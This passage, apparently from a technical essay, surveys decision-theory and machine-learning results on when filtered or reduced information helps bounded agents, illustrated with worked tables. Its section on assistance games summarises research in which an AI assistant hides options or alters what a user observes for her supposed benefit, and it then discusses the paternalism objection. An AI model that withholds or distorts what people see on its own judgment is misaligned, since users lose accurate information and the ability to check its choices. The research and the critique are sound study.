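Halpern and Pass also consider an agent that loses a fixed amount of utility for each piece of evidence it reads. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being faulty, and an operator earns 1 for judging it correctly and 0 otherwise. Three independent reports are each right 70% of the time, and reading each one lowers her payoff by 0.08. A colleague could instead give her only the majority verdict, and reading that would also lower her payoff by 0.08. The majority is right if all three reports are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

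| What she reads | Chance of being right | Expected cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| One report | 70% | 0.080 | 0.620 |
| Two reports, and the third if they disagree | 78.4% | 0.194 | 0.590 |
| All three reports | 78.4% | 0.240 | 0.544 |
| The majority verdict | 78.4% | 0.080 | 0.704 |

If she is given the three reports, she reads one and stops. The verdict is a garbling of those reports, but with it she is right more often and spends no more effort.

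The gain in accuracy depends on how much effort reading takes. If the effort per report were below about 0.059, she would read a second one, and a third if the first two disagreed, and would be right 78.4% of the time without help. The verdict would then save her effort but would not improve her decisions.

Producing the verdict also takes effort. If reading each report takes the colleague 0.08 as well, he uses 0.24 to make one operator 0.084 better off. The arrangement is worthwhile only if reading takes him less effort than it takes her, or if at least three operators use the same verdict.

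No one has to withhold the reports in this example. If the operator receives them along with the verdict, she reads only the verdict, because no single report could change her mind. She can ignore information, but she lacked a summary that took little effort to read.

### Withholding to direct attention

Removing information can help even when the agent can extract any summary it likes. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a well-meaning *principal*, such as a teacher or a doctor, who decides what information to make available to an agent. The agent then decides how much of it to take in. Both want a good decision, but only the agent has to make the effort of paying attention, and the principal ignores that effort.

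They prove that full disclosure is best for the principal in every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning only two possible states. With two states, information can only help the agent tell one from the other, so the agent cannot focus on the wrong distinction. With three or more, the agent chooses both how much to learn and what to learn about, and the principal may do better to withhold information about some aspects so that the agent attends to others.

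Withholding information cannot raise the agent's own payoff minus effort, because the agent could learn the same things from the full material with the same effort. Good's theorem therefore still holds for this measure. But withholding information can improve the agent's decision even while lowering its payoff minus effort.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work this out for a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The answer to each question is false (−1), uncertain (0) or true (1). The student may give any number from −1 to 1, and he loses the square of its distance from the correct answer, so his best response is the average of the three possible answers, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. He also loses κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning, because attention takes effort. A higher κ means it takes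 more effort. Each belief is a point whose three coordinates are the probabilities he assigns to the three answers.

Let the three answers be equally likely and let κ be 1. If the teacher discloses everything, the student does best to learn only which way to lean. He leans towards true when the answer is true, towards false when it is false, and either way at random when it is uncertain. When he leans towards true, he gives true a probability of 2/3 and uncertain a probability of 1/3, so he answers 2/3. If the teacher tells him only whether the answer is false, he takes in the whole message and answers −1 for false and ½ otherwise.

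| | Squared error | Attention cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student learns nothing | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Full disclosure, student chooses what to learn | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Student hears only "false" or "not false" | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Student takes in everything | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The filter cuts his squared error by a quarter because it leads him to work harder. But he is worse off by his own reckoning, because the extra effort matters more to him than the improvement.

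Lipnowski and colleagues give a test of whether the student will attend to every distinction in a set of messages. The test orders the messages by the answers they lead to and requires that, for each neighbouring pair, the distance between the two answers be at least √κ times the distance between the two beliefs. Under full disclosure, "false" and "uncertain" lead to answers 1 apart but to beliefs 1.41 apart, so the student will not make the effort to separate them fully. Once the teacher merges "uncertain" with "true", the two remaining messages lead to answers 1.5 apart and beliefs 1.22 apart, so the distinction is worth his effort and he learns it completely.

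The best filter changes with the price of attention. With equally likely answers, the results are as follows.

| Price of attention κ | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Disclose everything |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and some false answers as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Merge the uncertain answers with one of the extremes |
| 1.5 to 2 | Present uncertain answers sometimes as true and sometimes as false |
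| Above 2 | Nothing helps, since the student ignores everything |

Presenting extreme answers as uncertain produces rare but large errors, while the reverse produces smaller, more frequent ones. A teacher who misjudges how much effort attention takes will therefore choose the wrong filter, and when it takes little, any filter makes the student's answers worse.

### Paying attention to the stakes

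In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the agent spends effort learning about the state, as when an analyst studies data. In Bloedel and Segal's (2021) *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, the agent spends effort working out which message it has received, as when a manager reads a memo. This effort is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the agent perceives. The agent then chooses whether to act, and acting may bring a gain or a loss.

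With full disclosure, the reader reads carefully when the stakes are high and makes more mistakes when they are lower. A sender who shares the reader's aims does better to reveal low stakes fully but send the same message for medium and high stakes. The reader then examines medium-stakes cases more carefully, because the same message could mean the stakes are high. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that this raises the reader's total attention and the overall quality of the decisions. Similarly, the logit agent did better without knowing exactly how much was at stake.

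A bare recommendation to act or not would be simpler still, but Bloedel and Segal find that it is not the best policy, because the reader would sometimes ignore it. The sender must also be able to commit to a policy. In an earlier presentation, *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) show that a sender who cannot commit is tempted to exaggerate the stakes to get attention, even with the reader's interests at heart. Because the reader anticipates this, the sender can convey at most which action is better. A sender with other aims, such as a shop that profits from every sale, may instead supply distracting detail to induce mistakes.

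Bloedel and Segal also identify two cases in which a sender who shares the reader's aims should always disclose everything. One is the two-state case, as in *Attention Management*. The other is a reader with a fixed capacity for attention, who can take in information without effort up to a certain number of bits but cannot go beyond that limit. Because this reader has no effort to save, both reader and sender want the best decision the capacity allows, and disclosing more only gives the reader more choice about how to use that capacity.

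This matters for how one models a bounded agent. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish models in which computation lowers the agent's utility from models that cap how much the agent can compute. On Bloedel and Segal's account, attention management helps only the first kind of agent. But their result for capped agents depends on measuring capacity in bits that the reader can use to learn about any feature of the material. Such a reader could learn the majority verdict of three reports directly, using one bit, without reading the reports separately. A reader who has time to open only one report cannot do this, so she gains from being told the verdict even though her limit is a cap.

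### Limited memory

An agent whose memory is too small may have to ignore evidence that takes no effort to read. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003; final version 2014) models an agent that receives a long sequence of signals about which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal is right with probability ρ, and after each one there is a small chance that the sequence ends and the agent has to decide. The agent has only N memory states and a rule for which one to move to after each signal, so it cannot store the signals or an exact probability.

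Wilson shows that the best rule arranges the memory states in a line, from most confident in one answer to most confident in the other. In the middle, each signal moves the agent one step. At either end, the agent ignores contrary signals almost every time. When the expected number of signals is very large, its chance of deciding correctly approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1))

With three memory states and signals that are right 70% of the time, this is 84.5%. The figures below show how often the agent is right if it moves as just described, but with different probabilities of responding to a contrary signal in an end state. If it has to decide from the middle state, it guesses at random.

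| Response to a contrary signal at either end | Agent is right in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always moves | 75.3% |
| Moves one time in ten | 83.3% |
| Moves extremely rarely | nearly 84.5% |
| Never moves | 70.0% |

An agent that always moves spends too much time in the middle, where it knows least, while one that never moves is stuck with its first signal. An agent that moves rarely still leaves the wrong end more often than the right one, because contrary signals are more common at the wrong end.

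When signals differ in strength, Wilson's best rule ignores all but the strongest signal on each side. Suppose half the signals are right 70% of the time and the other half only 55%. An agent that has three memory states and moves one step after every signal is right 66.3% of the time. Filtering out the weaker signals would raise this to 75.3%, but it would not help an agent using Wilson's rule, which already ignores them. Chatterjee and Hu (2021) also find that good simplified rules for an agent with limited memory ignore some information and small differences between environments.

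These rules work well over a long stream of evidence but can work badly over a short one. In one of Wilson's examples, the same evidence can make two agents more certain of what each already believed. Each agent has four memory states and sees one low signal followed by two high ones. The agent that starts slightly inclined towards low moves to the low end after the first signal and probably stays there. The one that starts slightly inclined towards high moves down one state and then climbs to the high end.

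### The cost of deciding what to ignore

A better memory would never hurt such an agent if the agent made the best use of what it remembered. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, represent a decision problem as a tree of choices and chance events. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that the agent cannot tell apart because it never observed the difference or has forgotten it. Better information splits these groups, and the agent can still ignore the split, as in Savage's argument.

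Berker and colleagues then ask how much a given split could be worth. They divide the best expected payoff with the finer information by the best expected payoff with the coarser, and look for the largest ratio that any set of non-negative payoffs could produce. If a used car is equally likely to be good or bad and the buyer cannot tell which, the largest ratio is 2. It is reached when buying a good car and declining a bad one are each worth 1 and mistakes are worth 0, because an inspection then raises the buyer's expected payoff from ½ to 1.

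Larger problems can be analysed with a graph in which each point is an outcome the better-informed agent can reach. A line joins two outcomes if no single plan of the less-informed agent allows for both. In one example, five equally likely outcomes form a ring, and each conflicts with its two neighbours. An agent with perfect recall can secure all five, but a forgetful one can secure at most two, so recall multiplies its payoff by up to 5/2. In general, the maximum multiplier is the largest *fractional chromatic number* among such graphs, a measure of how many groups of compatible outcomes are needed to cover all the outcomes when each may belong partly to several groups.

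Computing this number is hard. For an agent with perfect recall, deciding whether complete information could be worth at least a given ratio is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. For a forgetful agent, the corresponding question about restoring its recall is complete for a class one level higher, where even checking a proposed solution is believed to be intractable. Good approximations are also hard to compute. The value of complete information becomes tractable to compute when each information set contains only a few points.

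These results concern the largest gain over all possible payoffs, which a designer would want to know before the decisions are specified. They do not show that it is hard to calculate the value of one fact in one decision. An agent with perfect recall, known payoffs and a tree written out in full can do that by working backwards from the end. But the tree for a realistic problem may be far too large to write out.

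Working out what to ignore can therefore take effort too. Halpern and Pass face the same difficulty. Their agent needs to know the probability that each algorithm will finish in time and give the right answer, and they acknowledge that calculating these probabilities also takes computation. At some point the agent has to stop calculating and rely on a rule of thumb. They quote I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952, well before his theorem on free evidence, that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". A filter can spare the agent part of this work, but its designer then has to do it.

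### An assistant that limits what a person sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant as the filter. In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what she prefers. Each may see things the other does not. The assistant *interferes* if it gives her a garbled observation when another action with otherwise identical effects would have given her the better one.

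If the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, and she makes the best use of what she sees, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine whose logging is switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, she would not run it and would get 0. The best assistant switches logging on first, so she can run the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, which raises her expected payoff to ½.

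Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere. One is that it may have private information it cannot convey otherwise. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a package, and only the assistant can tell which of them will work with her other software. Its best action is to hide the versions that will not work. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the assistant uses its own knowledge to choose what to show. If the user knows the rule it follows, the shortened list gives her more information than the full one. The assistant does not need to hide anything if it can tell her what it knows without effort and in terms she understands.

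The assistant may also want to learn her preferences. It could make two similar computers look different to see which type she picks, then use the answer in later choices on her behalf. It wouldn't need to learn this way if she and the assistant could communicate freely in both directions.

The remaining reason is that the reader makes errors when choosing, and it can apply even if neither side has private information. A user has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can read a short summary and learn which setting is better, or read the full manual page and also learn by how much. She chooses by the logit rule, and her errors become rarer as a parameter β rises.

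| β | Expected payoff with the summary | Expected payoff with the full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.07 | 3.41 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

Emmons and colleagues use β = 1, where the summary is better. They suggest that the full page is also easier to misread, but their calculation includes no cost of reading. The summary does better only because the full page tells her, half the time, that little is at stake. At lower values of β, where she errs more often, the full page is better because she gains a lot from learning that the stakes are high. They prove that for every β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes. However, an assistant that misjudges how error-prone a person is may hide something she needed.

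In one simulation, an assistant can hide some of five products before a human chooses one. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product that is not hidden, and the assistant sees the second number for two of the products. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, in effect choosing for her, which raises her expected payoff from 1.00 to about 1.21. If she always picks the best product she can see, hiding four lowers her expected payoff from 1.33 to 1.21, while hiding only the least promising one raises it slightly, to 1.35. When the assistant has no private information, every additional product it hides lowers her payoff.

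### The objection from paternalism

These results assume an assistant that has exactly the person's goals, so they don't show that machines in general are justified in keeping things from people for their own good. In practice, a person may be unable to tell such an assistant from one that hides things for other reasons. Emmons and colleagues accept that real assistants might interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons. They suggest that an assistant could tell the user when it interferes and let her override it. Disclosure helps because a person who knows the assistant's rule can still form accurate probabilities from what it shows her, even if she is less certain than she would otherwise be.

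Whether an override would preserve the benefit depends on why the filter helps. The operator with three reports prefers the verdict because it leaves her better off by her own standard. The user choosing between two settings at β = 1 has no reason to open the full page. If she knows about her errors, she prefers the summary, and if she thinks she never errs, she expects 4 from either one. But the student would use the override every time, because full disclosure reduces his total loss from 0.500 to 0.444. His answers would then get worse again.

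Withholding information against the agent's wishes is therefore hardest to justify when the agent both makes the effort and lives with the consequences, as the student does. It is easier to justify when other people bear the consequences. Lipnowski and colleagues mention research by Lester, Persico and Visschers on trials where examining evidence takes jurors effort and a judge can reduce sentencing errors by excluding some of it. Jurors might prefer to choose what to examine, but the defendant has more at stake than they do.

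## Preprocessing for agents with limited representations

An agent can read all its input without effort and still be unable to combine what it reads. Suppose A and B are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the state is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An ideal agent that sees both bits knows the state. A one-bit reader can base its answer on A or B but not both. Whichever bit it uses, the other is equally likely to match or differ, so the reader is right 50% of the time, as it would be with no input.

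Now suppose a clerk computes the exclusive-or of A and B, reverses it at random one time in ten, and passes on the result as a single bit. The clerk sees only A and B, so the message is a garbling of the pair. Replacing the pair with this message lowers an ideal agent's accuracy from 100% to 90% but raises the one-bit reader's from 50% to 90%.

This reader updates correctly and picks the best answer available to it, and attention takes it no effort. The only rule it cannot use is "answer 1 if the bits differ", whereas Good's theorem assumes an agent that can use every rule.

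### Measuring what a reader can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure usable information by a quantity they call *predictive V-information*. V is the set of models the agent can use, called its *predictive family*. Each model f takes an observation x, or a blank if there is none, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y, the quantity the agent wants to predict. The one-bit reader's family contains every model that uses only A, only B or neither.

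If a model gave probability q to the value that actually occurred, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 0 for a correct forecast made with certainty and 1 for a forecast of one half, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the input is blank. V-information is the difference between the two:

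I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

With no input, the one-bit reader's best forecast is 50:50, which has a loss of 1 bit. Its best forecast is still 50:50 with A and B, so the pair contains 0 bits of usable information for this reader. With the clerk's message, its best model assigns 90% probability to the value in the message. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the message contains about 0.53 bits of usable information for this reader.

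If V contains every possible model, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, and the pair provides a full bit. If V contains only linear models with normally distributed errors of fixed size, V-information becomes the R² of a linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y. Suppose a linear model must predict the square of a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The best straight line is flat, so R² is 0. If a filter removes the sign, a linear model can predict the square perfectly.

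V-information scores forecasts by logarithmic loss, which is only one of many possible payoffs. A filter that raises V-information may therefore not improve a particular decision, just as a signal with more bits can be worth less to an ideal agent than one with fewer.

### Ignoring everything, but not part

Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to satisfy *optional ignorance*. If a model in the family can produce a forecast, the family must also contain a model that produces that same forecast for every input and when there is no input. Many families of machine-learning models meet this condition because setting some weights to zero disconnects the input.

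The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative. This follows from Savage's argument, applied to a restricted set of models. Because the family contains a model that repeats the agent's best no-input forecast after every observation, H_V(Y | X) cannot exceed H_V(Y). Without the condition, a message can have negative value, as the clerk's messages did for the operator under standing orders.

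Optional ignorance lets a reader ignore its whole input, but not ignore a chosen part or process the input first. For raw data to be at least as good as a processed version t(X), the family would need to contain, for every model f, a model that applies t and then f. The one-bit reader has no model that first computes an exclusive-or. Raw input can therefore be less useful to it than processed input, though never less useful than no input. Underreacting agents showed the same pattern for a different reason.

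The condition gives little protection, as the example of a vote-counting reader shows. The reader receives three independent reports on a state with even odds. One report is right 90% of the time and the other two are coin tosses. The reader can either follow the majority, with whatever confidence is appropriate, or ignore all three reports. The majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which gives 0.12 bits of usable information. If a filter drops the two coin tosses, the reader is right 90% of the time and has 0.53 bits.

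The guarantee also holds only on average. *Pointwise V-information* compares the loss with and without the input in a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative. A correct message from the clerk improves the one-bit reader's forecast by 0.85 bits, and a wrong one worsens it by 2.32 bits. The average improvement over all cases is again 0.53 bits.

Finally, the definition of V-information assumes that the agent uses the best model in its family. Researchers estimate V-information by training one model with the input and another without it, then comparing their losses on new cases. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) treats the resulting error as negligible but warns that this may not hold if the dataset is too small. A model trained on few examples can do worse with an additional input even though its family satisfies optional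 ignorance.

### Decryption

Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two texts have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. A reader who understands ordinary language but cannot break the encryption gets almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore increases the reader's usable information, even though it adds no facts to the message.

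Mutual information cannot rise in this way. The *data processing inequality* states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating this inequality. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) prefer to say that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, whereas V-information is a different measure that need not obey it.

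Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with short videos of two handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot reveal their order. They instead estimated usable information by measuring how well an image-prediction network could predict one frame from another, and from this they recovered the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps apart.

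Some measures designed for bounded observers do satisfy a data processing inequality. *Computational relative entropy* (2025), a paper on quantum information, proves one for its own measure. V-information also satisfies one when the reader could have done the processing t itself, because the reader's family of models then includes those that apply t first.

### Dropping, merging and recoding

A filter can drop whole items, merge different values into one, or recode the input without losing information. A written summary usually does all three. The table shows what each operation does for the one-bit reader. The second column gives the number of bits, out of the two in the original pair, that nobody could recover from the filtered input.

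| What the reader receives | Bits lost | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| A only (dropping) | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Exclusive-or only (merging) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Exclusive-or and B (recoding) | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| The clerk's noisy message | 1.47 | 90% | 0.53 |

The recoded pair keeps all the information, since anyone who knows B and the exclusive-or can work out A. It helps the reader as much as merging does. So the whole benefit of the clerk's message comes from his calculation, and none comes from destroying information. His noise leaves the reader ten percentage points worse off.

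Even the vote-counting reader doesn't need less information. Suppose a filter reverses all three reports only when both coin tosses contradict the good report. The majority then always matches the original good report, and anyone who knows the scheme can undo the reversals. The reader is right 90% of the time, the same as when the filter drops the coin tosses.

Recoding results does not help agents that update or choose badly. The halfway agent and the logit agent respond only to the Bayesian posterior, which recoding leaves unchanged, so a filter helps them only when it merges results.

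If people or models do better with a short summary than with the full record, an experimenter cannot yet conclude that less information helped. The experimenter needs to test a version that has the summary's form but keeps all the information, such as the summary followed by the full record. If readers do as well with that version, the gain came from the new form. If they do worse, the extra material hurt their performance, perhaps because reading it took effort. The experimenter also has to check that whoever wrote the summary used no outside knowledge, because that could add information.

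Dropping and merging also need separate tests, because a designer can safely drop an item only if they know it is irrelevant, whereas merging two values safely requires knowing that the difference between them is irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues measure what a filter has removed using *conditional V-information*, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions when it receives the full input as well as the filtered one. The filtered input passes their *sufficiency* test if this improvement is below a threshold they set at 0.01 bits. They also measure how much a model can learn from the filtered input alone.

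One of their datasets contains tweets that people have labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The full tweets gave a small language model 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words gave it 0.563 bits, or 87% as much. In a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the full text gave a different model 0.969 bits, and the words that the two sentences shared gave it 0.289 bits. Both models did better with the full text, so they could make at least some use of the words that the filter dropped.

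The results of these tests depend on which model is used. For the one-bit reader, a filter that keeps A and drops B passes the sufficiency test because B adds nothing this reader can use, but the same filter removes all the useful information for a reader that can combine two bits. Xu and colleagues found this problem in practice in *fair representation learning*, which tries to remove sensitive attributes such as race or gender from data. On three standard datasets, one family of neural networks could often recover the attribute from features trained to hide it from another family.

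### Epiplexity

V-information measures how well a given input predicts a given target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a bounded learner can extract from data before anyone has chosen a target. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimizes

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

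The second term is the length of the data when encoded using the program. At the minimum, the length of the program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the regularities worth writing into a program. The second term is then the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that assigns every string the same probability. A repeating pattern of zeros and ones has little of either. A *pseudorandom generator* expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. That string has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as real coin tosses, but its Shannon entropy is no greater than the seed's.

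Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas with cellular automata, which are rows of cells where each cell changes at every step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules, all equally short and requiring the same amount of computation to run. The models soon predicted perfectly under one rule and made no progress under another. They improved slowly and steadily under the third, for which the estimated epiplexity was high.

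Epiplexity adds two things to V-information. It separates structure that a learner can acquire from noise that it cannot, whereas V-entropy measures only unpredictability. It also accounts for the computation needed to find a good model. V-entropy limits the computation a model may use to make a prediction, but it assumes that the agent already has the best such model. Finzi and colleagues' estimates also include the computation used in training.

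Their chess experiment shows that a lossless change of form can also affect learning, and that the form easiest to predict is not always the best to learn from. They trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. The position-first format is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position, and it also had higher epiplexity. After further training, models from both formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were better at judging which side was ahead.

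Replacing small patches of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook loses information, because it merges patches that look alike. Finzi and colleagues found that this substantially raised the estimated epiplexity of image data, probably because the models could then attend to larger structures instead of exact pixel values. They based the estimate on published formulas for how a model's loss falls with size and data, and did not test whether the replacement led to better decisions.

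They also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, not its relevance, so data with higher epiplexity may teach a model nothing useful for a particular task. A later paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), extends the idea by setting separate limits on the observer's model size and on the computation it uses when running. It concludes that models learning from self-generated data need material that is neither too simple nor too hard for them. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that existing ways of estimating epiplexity do not provide a signal that takes little compute and that a system could optimize directly during training.

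### Merging before the measurement

Merging can sometimes help even an ideal agent if it happens before the measurement. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) call a change to a measurement's input a *pre-garbling*, whereas an ordinary garbling changes the output.

In their simplest case, preprocessing discards no information. Suppose a line always transmits "off" correctly but turns "on" into "off" one time in ten. A machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and the right action is worth 2 if the machine is faulty and 1 if it is sound. If "on" means faulty, the expected payoff is ½ × 0.9 × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.4. If "off" means faulty instead, the more important state gets the reliable signal, and the expected payoff rises to 1.45.

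The paper's more surprising example merges two states. It can be illustrated with a machine that is sound, worn or cracked. Oiling a worn machine or replacing a cracked one is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The operator sees only a warning lamp. In one arrangement the lamp responds to the machine itself, and in the other it responds to a stand-in, which is cracked if the machine is cracked and otherwise is sound or worn with equal probability.

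| Condition | Probability | Lamp lights for the machine | Lamp lights for the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3/8 | never | 1/3 of the time |
| Worn | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Cracked | 1/4 | always | always |

In both arrangements, it is optimal for the operator to oil the machine when the lamp is dark and replace it when the lamp is lit. She earns 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 with the direct lamp and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 with the stand-in, even though the lamp's mutual information with the machine's condition falls from 0.66 bits to 0.31.

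Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical because merging can only destroy information, but it is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. Under the theorem, an agent cannot gain from a garbling of what it sees, whereas the stand-in changes how the world produces what it sees. An operator who watches the direct lamp could not imitate the other arrangement, because when the lamp is lit she does not know whether the machine is worn or cracked. The direct lamp often lights for worn machines, which she needs to tell apart from cracked ones. The stand-in moves some of those errors to sound machines, where they do no harm.

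A related puzzle in the same paper has a similar answer. The operator prefers the stand-in lamp, even though both lamps are equally good at showing whether the machine is cracked and the stand-in carries no other information. Her preference is not strange, because her payoffs also depend on whether the machine is worn or sound. If they depended only on whether it was cracked, the two lamps would be worth the same to her.

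The operator would do better than with the stand-in if the engineer made the lamp treat worn machines as sound. The lamp would then light only for cracked machines, and the operator would earn 5/8, the most possible. The benefit comes from fitting an imperfect instrument to the decision. Someone who selects passages from a finished record cannot gain in this way, because the record is already the output of the measurement.

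### Who pays for the filter

Finzi and colleagues give a bound on how much work a filter's designer can save the observer. Let f be a reversible program that turns an awkward form of the data into a convenient one, as decryption does. If the observer has enough extra time to run f, the shortest total description of the awkward form, counting both program and encoded data, is at most that of the convenient form plus the length of f and a constant. When f is short and the observer has time to run it, the observer therefore gains little from having someone else run it. For decryption, f includes the key, which may make up most of its length.

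The clerk and the one-bit reader together form an agent that sees both A and B and can compute their exclusive-or. More information doesn't hurt this combined agent. The reader does better with less only because the clerk has already processed the rest. A fair comparison between filtered and unfiltered input should therefore consider whether the filter's computation would have been more useful inside the reader.

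The designer must also know the task. The next table gives the one-bit reader's accuracy when it might have to predict A, B or their exclusive-or.

| What the reader receives | Predicting A | Predicting B | Predicting the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or only | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or and B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A, B and exclusive-or | 100% | 100% | 100% |

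The third row shows that a recoding can harm a bounded reader even though it loses no information. The last row suggests that it is safer to add the processed item and keep the originals. This works for a reader that can pick out the item it needs, but may not work for one that counts votes. A designer also can't add every item that might be useful, because 20 input bits form more than a million groups whose exclusive-or might matter. The designer therefore still has to guess which questions the reader will face.

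In particle physics, a wrong guess about which data to keep cannot be undone. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, far more than physicists can keep (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*). Automatic filters select which ones to record within microseconds, and no later analysis can recover the rest. Grosso and colleagues count filtering and compression among the ways designers build assumptions into a learning system. Such assumptions help when they are right, since a system that already respects a known symmetry of nature needs fewer examples. But a system that enforces the symmetry perfectly cannot discover new physics that breaks it.

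## Systems that learn from limited or misleading data

Most of the agents so far knew what their signals meant. A system that learns from examples has to estimate what they mean, and every extra input gives it more to estimate. When examples are scarce, errors in these estimates can outweigh the benefit of the extra input. Collecting more examples fixes this problem, but it may not help when the system learns a pattern that really holds in its training data and fails once the system starts to act.

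### Too many shades to learn

Suppose a machine has a warning lamp that is red whenever the machine is faulty and green whenever it is sound. A trainee who doesn't know the code can learn it from one faulty machine and one sound one. Now suppose the lamp has many shades, half of them red and half green, with each shade equally common within its colour. A second trainee records the exact shade and treats each one as unrelated to the others. After seeing ten faulty machines and ten sound ones, he knows what to do about the shades he has seen but must guess about the rest. With n shades, the chance that he has not seen the next machine's shade is (1 − 2/n)^10, and on average half of his guesses are wrong.

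| Number of shades | Second trainee's error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 17.4% |
| 100 | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 49.0% |

The shade determines the colour, so an ideal agent does equally well with either. The second trainee does worse because splitting two colours into many shades leaves him with too few examples of each shade.

This example adapts one that Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, used to explain a result from Hughes (1968), *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*. Hughes studied the average accuracy of a classifier whose measurements can fall into any of n cells. For each of two classes, he treated every way of spreading the probability over the cells as equally likely. His classifier counts the training examples of each class in each cell and uses the counts as if they were the true probabilities. Duin reproduces Hughes'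 figures for two equally common classes.

| Training examples per class | Best number of cells | Average error at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 41.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 34.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 26.1% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 25.0% |

Beyond the best number of cells, the error rises again. Researchers call this the *Hughes effect*, or *peaking*, because accuracy peaks and then falls. Duin was surprised by how early it begins. Five yes-or-no measurements already make 32 cells, too many for a thousand examples per class to support.

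When one class makes up 80% of cases, the error in Hughes' curves rises above 20%, so the classifier does worse than always guessing the common class. Duin reports that Abend, Harley and Chandrasekaran traced this to the use of raw counts. Adding one to every count, which follows from Bayes' rule under Hughes' assumptions, keeps the error below 20%. But the peak remained, so a Bayesian with the right prior seemed to do worse with a finer signal that was free, which Good's theorem rules out.

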